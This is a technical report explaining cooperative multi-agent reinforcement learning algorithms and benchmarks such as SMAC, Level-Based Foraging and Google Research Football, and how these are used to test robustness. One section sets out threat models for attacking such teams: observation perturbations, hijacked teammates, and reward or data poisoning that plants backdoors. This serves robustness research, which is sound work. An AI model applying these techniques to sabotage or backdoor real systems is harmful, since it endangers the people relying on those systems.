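# Benchmarks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Their Use in Testing Robustness to Adversarial Manipulation

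## Team tasks and centralised training with decentralised execution

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn one shared reward. In single-agent reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome (the reward), and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase its total reward over time (the return). The cooperative approach suits fleets of self-driving cars, traffic signals or swarms of robots, but researchers develop and compare their methods mostly in simulated games. They also use these games to test how a trained team responds when somebody tampers with what its members see, do or learn from. Understanding the results requires some familiarity with the formal model of a team task, the usual way of training a team, and a few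 terms from computer security.

### A team task as a Dec-POMDP

The standard model for team tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For example, suppose two warehouse robots hold opposite ends of a long pallet and have to get it out of a room with two exits, A and B. Exit B is always free, but half the time a fallen crate blocks A. Each robot has a camera that correctly shows whether A is blocked nine times in ten, and the robots cannot talk to each other. At every step, each robot can push towards A, push towards B, or look again. The team earns 8 for leaving by A, 6 for leaving by B, and nothing for pushing together into the crate. If one robot pushes and the other does not push the same way at the same moment, the pallet snaps and the team loses 12.

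Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines a Dec-POMDP by the following elements.

| Element | Meaning | In the pallet task |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | the set of agents | robot 1 and robot 2 |
| $S$, with starting distribution $b_0$ | the possible states of the world | "A open" or "A blocked", each with probability 1/2 |
| $A_i$ | the actions of agent $i$ | push to A, push to B, look |
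| $T(s, a, s')$ | the probability that joint action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ | looking changes nothing; any push ends the episode |
| $R(s, a)$ | the reward, one number for the team | 8, 6, 0 or −12 |
| $O_i$ | what agent $i$ may observe | a reading of "open" or "blocked" |
| $O(a, s', o)$ | the probability of joint observation $o$ after $a$ has led to $s'$ | each camera is right with probability 0.9, independently of the other |
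| $H$ | the horizon, or number of steps | 6 |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, a weight on later rewards | 1, which is usual when the horizon is finite |

An agent's history $h_i$ is the record of what it has done and observed so far, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The team's joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

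The team's policy is decentralised because robot 1's factor in this product depends on $h_1$ but not on $h_2$. Many algorithms also estimate $Q(h, a)$, the expected return if the team takes joint action $a$ after joint history $h$ and then follows its policy.

Observation history matters a good deal even in this example. If each robot looks once and trusts the reading, the team earns about 3.5 on average, because the cameras give different readings in 18% of episodes, which always breaks the pallet. Ignoring the cameras and always pushing to B earns 6. Looking five times and going with the majority earns about 6.7, close to the 7 that a team with perfect sight would average. Some researchers nevertheless use policies that react only to the latest observation, which Amato warns can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

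Letting robots act on remembered observations greatly increases the number of policies to search. With three actions, two observations and six steps, each robot has roughly $3^{2^6}$, or $3.4 \times 10^{30}$, deterministic policies, and the team has the square of that. If both robots could see the true state, the team would have 81 policies. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, so the computation grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, whereas a fully observed problem can be solved in polynomial time. Practical algorithms therefore look for good policies without guaranteeing that they are optimal.

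### Why teams are hard to train

A lone agent with a poor camera can keep looking until it is sure, but a robot in a team can be sure of what it sees and still fail because it does not know what its partner has seen. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) call partial observability meaningful only when one agent observes something that is relevant to another agent's choice and that the other agent neither knows nor can infer. Otherwise, each agent can ignore the missing information or work it out alone, and the task is only nominally decentralised.

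The shared reward causes a separate problem, called credit assignment. When the pallet snaps, the robot that read the doorway correctly receives the same −12 as the one that did not. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways in which this disrupts learning. An agent that learns alone receives "spurious" rewards that come from what unseen teammates did. A single central learner that controls every agent can end up with a "lazy" one. In the paper's example, a football team learns from goals alone. Once one player has become the better scorer, the weaker player's shots lower the team's average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

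Gradient estimates get noisier as the team grows. Suppose that $N$ agents each toss a fair coin between two actions and that the team scores only if all of them pick action 1. One sampled episode then moves the policies in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, about one in a thousand for ten agents. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives this scaling. Its proposition as printed rewards any unanimous choice, but the true gradient in that game is zero by symmetry when all agents start with fair coin tosses, so the argument works only if one particular unanimous choice is rewarded.

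Teammates also change as they learn. Early in training, robot 2 pushes more or less at random, and robot 1 learns that pushing to A usually breaks the pallet. Later, robot 2 may have settled on A, and the same action after the same history earns a reward of 8. From robot 1's perspective, the environment has changed, a problem known as non-stationarity. The usual convergence guarantees for single-agent Q-learning no longer hold, and stored experience becomes outdated because it reflects a teammate's old behaviour.

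### Training with the whole team's information

A central controller that runs the team as a single agent would avoid much of this. However, it needs fast and reliable communication while the team is acting, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. A designer also can't simply train such a controller and then split it up, because it may have learned to make robot 1's action depend on what robot 2 saw.

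Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the common compromise, in which the learning algorithm may use anything available during training, such as the true state, every agent's observations and actions, or the other agents' network parameters, but each finished policy uses only its own agent's history. The idea came from the planning literature, where a planner worked out policies for the whole team and each member then carried out its own part. Amato knows of no formal definition and takes the term to cover any central information or coordination used in learning but not at execution. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CTDE is still the dominant approach to cooperative problems and is a design principle that several different algorithms follow.

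Simulated benchmarks suit this scheme unusually well because a simulator must compute the full state to run, so that state is already available to pass to the learner. In the combat tasks of *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), the learner can have data on every unit on the map, while each unit observes only what is within a fixed sight range. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) states that a policy under evaluation may use neither the global state nor another agent's observations. A team that has to learn on the job, with no simulator or laboratory phase beforehand, must instead learn in a decentralised way.

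### Independent learning: IPPO

The simplest method ignores the team structure. In independent learning each agent learns from its own observations and the team reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Independent PPO (IPPO) does this with proximal policy optimisation, a popular single-agent algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The algorithm gets its expectation from a critic, a second network $V_i$ that estimates the return from agent $i$'s local history. The advantage compares one step's outcome with that estimate:

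$$A_i = R + \gamma V_i(h_i') - V_i(h_i)$$

Here $h_i'$ is the history one step later. With $\rho_i = \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) / \pi_i^{old}(a_i \mid h_i)$, the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, each agent maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Clipping limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. With this setting, if a robot has been pushing to A half the time and found it better than expected, raising that probability above 0.6 in one round doesn't increase the objective any further. The researchers suspect that this limit also reduces non-stationarity.

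In their version of IPPO, all agents share one policy network and one critic network, which learn from every agent's data, so Amato classifies IPPO as CTDE despite the label "independent". IPPO has no estimator that takes in team-wide information, and this report uses "independent learning" in that sense from here on.

### Value factorisation: VDN and QMIX

Value factorisation starts from an estimate of the team's value and builds it out of one function per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, use a plain sum:

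$$Q(h, a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Training is central. The algorithm adds up the agents' numbers and compares the sum with a target made from the reward just received and the best values at the next step:

$$y = R + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i', a_i')$$

A slightly older copy of the networks supplies the values in the target, which stabilises learning. The algorithm then backpropagates the squared error through the sum into each agent's network, so nobody has to design a reward for individual agents. The separate $Q_i$ are scores trained only so that their sum is accurate, and they do not individually predict any return. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest score, which also maximises the total because the total is a sum. For ten robots with three actions each, finding the best joint action takes ten short searches instead of one search through 59,049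 combinations.

A sum is a narrow class of functions, however, and QMIX widens it. Rashid and colleagues observed that separate choices agree with the joint choice under a weaker condition, namely that raising any agent's score never lowers the team's:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX meets the condition by construction, because the small mixing network that combines the agents' scores into $Q_{tot}$ has only non-negative weights. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, generate these weights from the global state and apply an absolute-value function to keep them non-negative. If the state were a direct input to the mixing network, $Q_{tot}$ could only rise with each state feature, whereas the hypernetworks let it depend on the state in any way. The loss is again the squared gap between $Q_{tot}$ and a target of reward plus next-step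 value. At execution, the agents use only their own scoring networks, without the mixing network or hypernetworks.

A two-step game in the same paper demonstrates the gain over VDN. Agent 1 first chooses between two rooms. In the first room, every pair of actions gives a reward of 7. In the second, the reward is 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if both choose B. No sum of individual scores can produce these rewards. VDN estimated the best outcome in the second room at 6.51, so it chose the first room and received 7. QMIX learned the rewards correctly and received 8. VDN still picks the best actions within either room, but its error affects the first step, where the choice of room depends on the estimated value of what follows.

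### Centralised critics: MADDPG and MAPPO

In the other main family of methods, each agent has its own policy network, the actor, and only the critic receives the extra information. The critic evaluates actions during training and isn't needed when the team acts, so it can use all the information available in training.

MADDPG, from Lowe and colleagues, is for continuous actions such as a steering angle. Agent $i$ has a deterministic policy $\mu_i(o_i)$ with parameters $\theta_i$, and a critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that takes in all the agents' actions together with $x$, which may be the joint observations or the state. The policy then moves in the direction that the critic rates as an improvement:

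$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\ \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big], \quad a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$$

The critic takes every agent's action as input to address non-stationarity. Given the state and all the agents' actions, the probabilities of what happens next stay the same even as the policies change. Each agent has its own critic, so the method can also handle agents with opposed rewards. The original policies use only a single observation, whereas Amato recommends using histories. Amato also reports that the algorithm is no longer widely used, although its centralised critic has spread.

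MAPPO applies the same idea to PPO. Its objective for each actor is the clipped expression that IPPO uses, except that the advantage comes from a critic with team-wide input:

$$A = R + \gamma V(h') - V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the joint history of all agents. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) presents MAPPO as an empirical case for PPO with simple modifications, not as a new algorithm. IPPO and MAPPO differ so little that comparing them isolates the effect of the centralised critic fairly well. In theory, the centralised critic is not guaranteed to help. Amato notes that, under mild assumptions, centralised and local critics give the same policy gradient in expectation.

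Implementations often give the critic the state $s$ but not the history, which Amato calls unsound under partial observability. In the pallet task, a critic of the form $V(s)$ has one value for "A open" and one for "A blocked". In either state, it gives a team with five agreeing readings the same value as a team with none, although the first team is better placed. Looking again therefore appears worthless, and the actors learn to push at once. A critic that receives both history and state avoids this bias. QMIX can use the state safely because its agents still choose actions using scores that depend on their own histories.

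### A game that monotonic mixing cannot represent

Suppose the two robots are at the last step and both know that exit A is open. Only the two pushes remain.

| | Robot 2 pushes to A | Robot 2 pushes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 pushes to A | 8 | −12 |
| Robot 1 pushes to B | −12 | 6 |

The reward is 8 if both robots go to A, 6 if both go to B, and −12 if they go to different places. Each robot's better action therefore depends on what the other does at the same moment.

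If QMIX could reproduce these four numbers, some function $f$, non-decreasing in both inputs, would satisfy $f(Q_1(A), Q_2(A)) = 8$ and $f(Q_1(B), Q_2(A)) = -12$. Robot 2's score is the same in both expressions, so the higher output requires $Q_1(A) > Q_1(B)$. The right-hand column gives $f(Q_1(B), Q_2(B)) = 6$ and $f(Q_1(A), Q_2(B)) = -12$, which by the same reasoning requires $Q_1(B) > Q_1(A)$, a contradiction. VDN fails too, because a sum is also monotonic. Rashid and colleagues state more generally that QMIX cannot perfectly represent any value function in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step.

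A monotonic function that cannot represent a game's payoffs can still lead the team to the best joint action. If training covers all four combinations equally, the monotonic function with the smallest squared error assigns 8 to the pair (A, A) and −6 to the other three, so the robots correctly choose A. But if each robot pushes to A in only 30% of training episodes, the best monotonic fit ranks B above A for both robots, and the team receives only 6. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this failure relative overgeneralisation and describe it as common in tasks where agents must coordinate and a partial attempt is punished.

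Independent learners face the same problem. If robot 2 pushes to A with probability $q$, then A is worth $20q - 12$ to robot 1 and B is worth $6 - 18q$, so A is better only when $q$ exceeds 9/19 (about 0.47). A centralised critic can represent all four payoffs exactly, but the policy gradient still weights them by the partner's current policy, so it changes sign at the same threshold. More expressive factorisations such as QPLEX can in principle represent this game, because they only need the robots' individual scores to identify the best joint action, and scores that favour A for both robots do this. The scores don't also have to rank every other combination consistently.

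### The vocabulary of attack

So far the cameras have erred at random and both robots have tried to earn the reward. Work on adversarial manipulation drops one or both assumptions. The size of the damage it reports is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker can see, what it can change, when and by how much, and what it aims to achieve. In the pallet task, for example, the attacker might know whether A is open, be able to reverse some of robot 2's readings while the team is acting, and aim to make the pallet snap.

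The attack budget limits the size, number or share of the changes. If a robot takes the majority of five readings, an attacker who can reverse one of them turns a correct majority into a wrong one in about 7% of episodes, when exactly three readings were right. An attacker who can reverse three always overturns a correct majority. The policy and the attacker's skill are the same in both cases, so a claim that a team "fails under attack" is incomplete unless it states the budget.

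When observations are lists of numbers, researchers usually express the attacker's budget as a limit on a norm, which measures the total size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry, and the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring signs. If an observation has four features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and every feature shifts by 0.1, the change has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L1 norm of 0.4. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 lets an attacker change every feature by up to 0.1, however many there are, while an L1 limit of 0.4 would also let the attacker change one feature by 0.4 and leave the rest alone. Converting a budget from one norm to the other requires knowing the number of features, and neither norm measures how many agents or time steps the attacker may target.

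The attacker's access to the victim also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's parameters and can calculate which small change to an input will do the most harm. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and must learn from the team's visible behaviour or practise on a substitute it has trained.

Attacks on CTDE systems can occur during execution or training. During execution, an attacker may alter the input of a trained agent (an observation attack) or take over one agent's actions while the others keep their trained policies (a compromised teammate). The critic or mixing network is no longer used at this stage, so harm can reach the other agents only through what they observe and through the shared outcome. During training, an attacker can poison the data by changing the rewards, observations or actions from which agents learn. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor,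 which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Centralised training gives poisoned data more ways to affect the team. A false reward enters the loss for every agent, VDN and QMIX propagate the resulting error back into every agent's network, and agents with shared parameters all learn from one agent's corrupted record.

Robustness is the return a fixed policy keeps during a disturbance, and resilience is the return it earns from a disturbed state after the disturbance has stopped. For example, a team of robots might hold its course well with a faulty camera but be unable to recover if the camera does lead it into the wrong corner of the room.

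## The benchmark environments and how they score a team

A benchmark environment fixes the elements of the Dec-POMDP and comes with a customary score, which may differ from the reward the agents train on. The choice of score affects how damaging an attack looks. For example, a team that has lost a fifth of its return may have stopped winning, or may have missed one item of food out of five.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

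SMAC uses only the combat from StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players also gather resources and build armies. A separate agent controls each allied unit, whereas in the normal game one player commands the whole army. The game's built-in scripted AI controls the enemy army. Samvelyan and colleagues turned off idle units' automatic return fire, so allied units defend themselves only if their agents learn to.

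The enemy army in SMAC follows a fixed script, so it is part of the transition function $T$, and the task is fully cooperative even though it depicts a battle. The army is therefore not an attacker in the threat-model sense. An attacker in a robustness study interferes with the agents themselves, in addition to anything the enemy army does.

Each agent observes a circle of radius 9 around its unit. For every other living unit inside the circle, it receives the distance, the relative x and y positions, the health, the shield (protection that an enemy must remove before it can reduce health) and the unit type. Teammates disappear from the observation when they die or leave the circle, so an agent can't tell which has happened. The central learner receives data on the whole map, which also include the agents' last actions and the time before each allied unit can attack again. The environment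 divides every feature by its maximum value, so an L-infinity limit lets an attacker change health and distance by up to the same fraction of their ranges.

An agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy, and a dead unit can only do nothing. Medivacs, which are healing units, heal a chosen teammate instead of attacking. The six basic actions plus one for each enemy give 7 actions on the map with a single enemy and 70 on the map with 64. Attacks are legal only within a range of 6, so a unit often sees an enemy before it can shoot it and has to approach first. At each step the environment supplies an action mask, which lists the legal actions. An adversary who controls a unit can therefore choose its worst legal action but can't make it attack an enemy that is out of range.

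The benchmark has 14 scenarios, or maps, which Samvelyan and colleagues sorted into three groups by how well the algorithms of 2019 performed on them.

| Group | Maps, with the learning team first |
|---|---|
| Easy | 2s_vs_1sc (2 Stalkers against 1 Spine Crawler); 2s3z (2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side); 3s5z (3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side); 1c3s5z (the same plus 1 Colossus a side); 10m_vs_11m (10 Marines against 11) |
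| Hard | 5m_vs_6m (5 Marines against 6); 3s_vs_5z (3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots); 2c_vs_64zg (2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings); bane_vs_bane (20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings a side) |
| Super-Hard | 3s5z_vs_3s6z (one extra enemy Zealot); 6h_vs_8z (6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots); 27m_vs_30m (27 Marines against 30); MMM2 (1 Medivac, 2 Marauders and 7 Marines against 1, 3 and 8); corridor (6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings) |

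Most maps reward focus fire, in which several units attack the same enemy until it dies, without wasting shots on one that is already about to die. Some maps also require a particular tactic. On 3s_vs_5z, the Stalkers have to retreat while shooting for at least 100 time steps, because Zealots beat them at close range. On corridor, the six Zealots must block a narrow passage together so that the Zerglings can't surround them.

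### How SMAC scores a battle

At every step the team earns points equal to the damage it has just dealt, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle. The environment then scales these points so that the highest possible total is about 20:

$$r_t = \frac{20}{M}\big(\text{damage}_t + 10 \cdot \text{kills}_t + 200 \cdot \text{win}_t\big)$$

Here $M$ is the largest number of raw points available on the map. This is a shaped reward, meaning it gives points for progress as well as for success. SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but Samvelyan and colleagues recommend the shaped version for fair comparisons.

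On 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight hand to hand. In StarCraft II, a Stalker has 80 points of health and 80 of shield, and a Zealot has 100 and 50. The enemy side can therefore absorb $2 \times 160 + 3 \times 150 = 770$ points of damage. Five kills add 50 and the victory adds 200, so $M$ is 1,020 if no shields recharge during the battle. The victory bonus accounts for 3.9 of the 20 points. A losing team that kills four enemies and leaves the last one barely alive earns 15.9.

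An average return of about 16 on 2s3z could come from a team that narrowly loses every battle, or from one that wins four battles in five and does no damage in the rest. The gap between return and success widens on larger maps, because the damage and kill points grow with the enemy army while the victory bonus stays at 200. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports that a team acting at random on 27m_vs_30m earns about 10 of the 20 points.

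The customary score is the win rate. Training pauses every 10,000 time steps while the team plays 32 test battles with exploration switched off, and the win rate is the share of battles in which it destroys the enemy army before the time limit. Running out of time counts as a defeat. Each battle counts for 3.1 percentage points, and for a team whose true win rate is 90%, the standard error of a single test is about 5 points. If the win rate falls from 94% to 88% under attack, the difference is only two battles and could easily be due to chance. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend five independent training runs, reported as a median with the 25th and 75th percentiles, which gives some protection against this.

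Many attack studies use the 2s3z map. Each of its five agents has 11 actions and observes up to nine other units with at least six features each, or at least 54 numbers in total. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.1, an attacker could change each of those 54 numbers by up to 0.1, for a total change of 5.4 (the L1 norm). An attacker who takes over one unit controls a fifth of the team. QMIX won 99% of its test battles on 2s3z in 2019, which leaves plenty of room to measure a fall. But a simple script that uses full knowledge of the map to send the whole team at the nearest enemy won 90%. A high win rate on 2s3z is therefore weak evidence of elaborate teamwork, and an attack that lowers it may have disrupted little more than focus fire. SMACv2, a later version, randomises the units and their starting positions to correct flaws in the original maps.

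### The other common environments

SMAC gives frequent rewards and has its agents fight a scripted enemy. Other environments differ in how often they give rewards, what opponents agents face, and what agents see and do.

| Environment | Learning agents | What each agent observes | Actions | Reward | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 2–27 | units within its sight range | discrete, with a mask | dense by default | scripted |
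| Multi-Agent Particle Environments | 2–6 | relative positions, often of everything | usually 5 discrete moves | dense | none, or a pretrained agent |
| Level-Based Foraging | usually 2–5 | the whole grid or a 5×5 window | 6 discrete | only when food is collected | none |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse | usually 2–4 | a 3×3 window | 4 discrete | very sparse | none |
| Google Research Football | up to 11 a side | an image, a small map or 115 numbers | 19 discrete, no mask | sparse or shaped | scripted, adjustable |
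| Hanabi | 2–5 | the other players' cards | discrete, in turns | one point per correct card | none |
| Overcooked | usually 2 | the whole kitchen | discrete | sparse | none |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | 2–6 | joint positions and speeds | continuous | dense | none |

### Particle tasks

The Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) place round agents and fixed landmarks on a two-dimensional plane. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) uses four of the MPE tasks, with episodes of 25 steps. In Speaker-Listener, the speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but can't move, while the listener can move but doesn't know the target. The speaker has three possible signals, and the two agents must learn a shared meaning for each. The partial observability is meaningful because the listener can't work out the target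 alone.

In Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. At every step the team loses the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent:

$$r = -\sum_{\text{landmarks } l}\ \min_{\text{agents } i} d(i, l)\ -\ \text{collision penalties}$$

If two landmarks are covered and the nearest agent to the third is 0.4 away, the reward is −0.4. The agents have to divide the landmarks among themselves, because a second agent at the same landmark adds no reward and risks a collision.

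Returns in Spread are never positive, so percentage changes in them mean little. Suppose an attack lowers the average return from −130 to −156, apparently a fall of 20%. Adding 6 to the reward at every step would not change the ranking of policies, but over 25 steps it would turn the same returns into 20 and −6, a fall of 130%. It is sounder to compare the loss with a fixed range, such as the gap between the returns of the trained team and those of a random one.

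The other two tasks, Adversary and Predator-Prey, were originally competitive. Papoudakis and colleagues made them cooperative by training all the agents with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes and then freezing the opponent's policy. In Predator-Prey, three learning agents chase the opponent, a faster prey, and share a reward for touching it. Scores depend on how well that prey learned to escape, so results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same frozen opponent.

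### Foraging, and why timing matters

Level-Based Foraging puts agents and items of food on a grid and gives each a level. An agent can move in four directions, wait, or try to load food from a neighbouring cell. Loading succeeds only if the combined level of the agents trying to load the food at the same time is at least the food's level. The observation lists the position and level of every item and agent, but in the partially observable version anything more than two cells away is shown as absent.

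The environment first works out a reward for each agent that takes part in loading:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{food level} \times \text{level of agent } i}{\text{sum of all food levels} \times \text{sum of the loading agents' levels}}$$

Suppose agents of levels 1 and 2 stand on either side of the only item on the grid, which has level 3. Neither can collect it alone. If both load in the same step, their individual rewards are $3 \times 1 / (3 \times 3) = 1/3$ and $3 \times 2 / (3 \times 3) = 2/3$. In the cooperative version, both agents train on the team total, which is 1.

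| | Agent 2 loads | Agent 2 does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 loads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 does anything else** | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1's expected reward for loading is $q$, the probability that agent 2 loads in the same step. If both agents choose among their six actions at random, they succeed in one step out of 36 on average. If agent 2 never loads, agent 1 gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, so each agent can learn the value of loading only while the other is also trying it. Before that, both have to wander to the same item.

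These agents are not penalized for a failed attempt, unlike the robots that break their pallet. Once an agent has reached the food, it can keep trying to load it until its partner arrives. If agent 1 arrives at step 4 and agent 2 at step 9, the team succeeds at step 9 without any signal between them, as long as agent 1 has not walked away. But if there are two level-3 items at opposite ends of the grid, each agent can end up trying to load a different one without success, so the agents need to agree on a place as well as a time.

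If the food were level 2, the credit problem would return, since agent 2 could collect it alone and agent 1 would receive the same reward.

Returns are easy to interpret because a team that collects every item always scores 1. Each item contributes its share of the sum of levels, so a team that collects a level-1 item and misses a level-3 item scores 0.25. The effect of sabotage varies widely between configurations. In tasks marked "coop", every item needs all the agents, so an attacker who makes one of them stand still reduces the return to 0, however good the other agents' policies are. When agents can collect most items alone, the same attack may reduce the return only slightly. The result therefore reflects the rules of the task at least as much as the robustness of the algorithm.

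### Warehouse robots and footballers

In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, which Papoudakis and colleagues released together with their version of the foraging task, robots must find requested shelves, pick them up and carry them to a goal at the bottom of the grid. Each delivery earns the team a reward of 1. Before fetching another shelf, the robot must put the delivered one down in an empty storage space, which earns nothing. Robots can turn left or right, move forward, and load or unload shelves. By default there are as many open requests as robots. The "hard" setting halves that number, which makes a lucky delivery during random exploration even less likely.

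By default, each robot sees only the 3×3 square around it. Its observation consists of 71 numbers, eight describing the robot and seven for each of the nine cells. All except the robot's coordinates are zeros or ones, which show, for example, whether a cell contains a shelf and whether anyone has requested that shelf. An attack that changes one of these entries from 0 to 0.1 gives the policy a value that no working warehouse would produce. The size of a change, which is what a norm bound limits, is therefore a poor guide to whether a real sensor fault could cause it.

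The return is the number of deliveries in an episode of 500 steps, and it has no fixed maximum. A team that hasn't learned the task has a return close to zero, so an attack can do almost no measurable harm.

Google Research Football (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) is a three-dimensional physics simulation of football under nearly full rules. Players have 19 actions, including running in eight directions, three kinds of pass and a slide tackle. They have no action mask, so unlike agents in SMAC they don't know which actions are feasible, as *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) points out. Observations can be a screen image, four small grids marking the players and the ball, or a vector of 115 numbers. The scripted opponent's difficulty can be set between 0 and 1, which changes how fast it reacts and decides.

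The simplest reward gives +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. Since teams rarely score early in training, a second version adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each of ten zones approaching the opponent's goal. A team can receive a full point from these zone rewards without scoring. Its total would also be 1 if it received all ten zone rewards, scored once and conceded once. An attack study that uses the shaped reward should therefore report the goal difference as well.

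Google Research Football began as a single-agent task, in which one policy controls the active player and simple rules move the rest of the team. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) describes a lack of standard settings and measures for multi-agent use, and proposes some. Many cooperative experiments use small scenarios from the "Football Academy", such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, while others run full matches. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes both. The simulator is random by default but has a deterministic mode, in which a fixed policy against a fixed opponent always produces the same match, so repeating the match adds no statistical evidence.

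### Cards, kitchens and shared bodies

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, each of whom sees everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play cards in a set order and can give only a limited number of hints. With the standard five colours of five cards, the maximum score is 25. A hint conveys facts about a card, but its timing can also show what the player giving it wants to happen next. Researchers therefore use the game to test zero-shot coordination, the ability of agents to interpret partners they have never trained with.

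Overcooked tests coordination between two cooks, who put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it as fast as possible. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) uses three layouts: a cramped room where the cooks get in each other's way, two separate areas with different advantages, and a ring-shaped room. The paper lists Overcooked among partially observable tasks, but Rutherford and colleagues describe it as fully observable. In the usual version, each cook sees the whole kitchen but does not know what the partner will do next.

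*FACMAC* (2020) introduced Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides control of one simulated robot among several agents. In Ant 4x2, four agents each control two joints of a four-legged robot. The actions are continuous forces instead of choices from a list, and the usual reward function rewards forward movement at every step. Because all the joints belong to one body, a disturbance to one agent physically affects the others almost at once, even if they don't observe it.

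### What the software collections add

Each environment originally came with its own code, so researchers using several had to connect their algorithms to each one separately. PettingZoo gives many multi-agent environments a common programming interface. PyMARL, released with SMAC, supplies algorithms, including QMIX and VDN. Its extension EPyMARL, from Papoudakis and colleagues, adds five more, among them IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG. It also lets researchers switch parameter sharing on or off, so they can measure how much a shared network spreads the effect of poisoned data.

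PyMARLzoo+, from Papadopoulos and colleagues, connects this family of algorithms to all the PettingZoo tasks and to Overcooked. It also adds three small grid tasks, PressurePlate, Capture Target and Box Pushing. In Box Pushing, two agents must push the large box at the same time from neighbouring cells, much as the foragers have to load together. Several of the PettingZoo tasks give agents images as input, which earlier comparisons of cooperative methods had mostly left out.

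JaxMARL speeds up training by running both the environment and the learning on a graphics processor. With random actions, Rutherford and colleagues measured 83 steps per second on the original 2s3z, and 2.7 million on their own version when 10,000 copies ran in parallel. The gain comes mostly from the parallel copies, and for a single copy of Spread the new code was about 15 times slower than the old. The gain also depends on the baseline used for comparison. On a laptop processor, Papoudakis and colleagues ran the larger map 3s5z at about 540 steps per second, more than six times the speed that JaxMARL's comparison gives for the smaller 2s3z. Still, faster simulation makes it practical to train many more teams and attackers, which is useful because five training runs are too few to show how much an attack's results vary.

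SMAX, the StarCraft-like environment in JaxMARL, reimplements many of the SMAC maps without the StarCraft II engine, representing units as discs on a plane. It replaces shields with extra health and leaves out Medivacs, Colossi and Banelings, so maps such as MMM2 are missing. SMAC's scripted enemy walks to a fixed location and fights whatever it meets, often without pursuing units that flee, while each enemy unit in SMAX searches using only local information. A team with equal forces could win half its battles by copying the SMAX script, so a win rate below 50% on such a map shows that the team has failed to learn.

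SMAX always assigns half of the total return to damage and half to winning. A narrow defeat earns about 79% of the maximum return on the original 2s3z map, but at most 50% on the SMAX version. An attack that turns every win into a narrow defeat would therefore look more than twice as damaging on SMAX if a study reported only returns, even though the win rate would fall from 100% to 0% on both. A paper that reports results on "2s3z" needs to state which implementation it used.

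### What current papers use

Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still test cooperative methods predominantly on SMAC and Google Research Football. They object that both environments emphasise countering an enemy team, while tasks such as foraging demand joint exploration and simultaneous action. The objection also matters for robustness, because when a team is attacked while fighting a scripted enemy, the result reflects both how much the attack disrupts cooperation and how well the enemy exploits the disruption.

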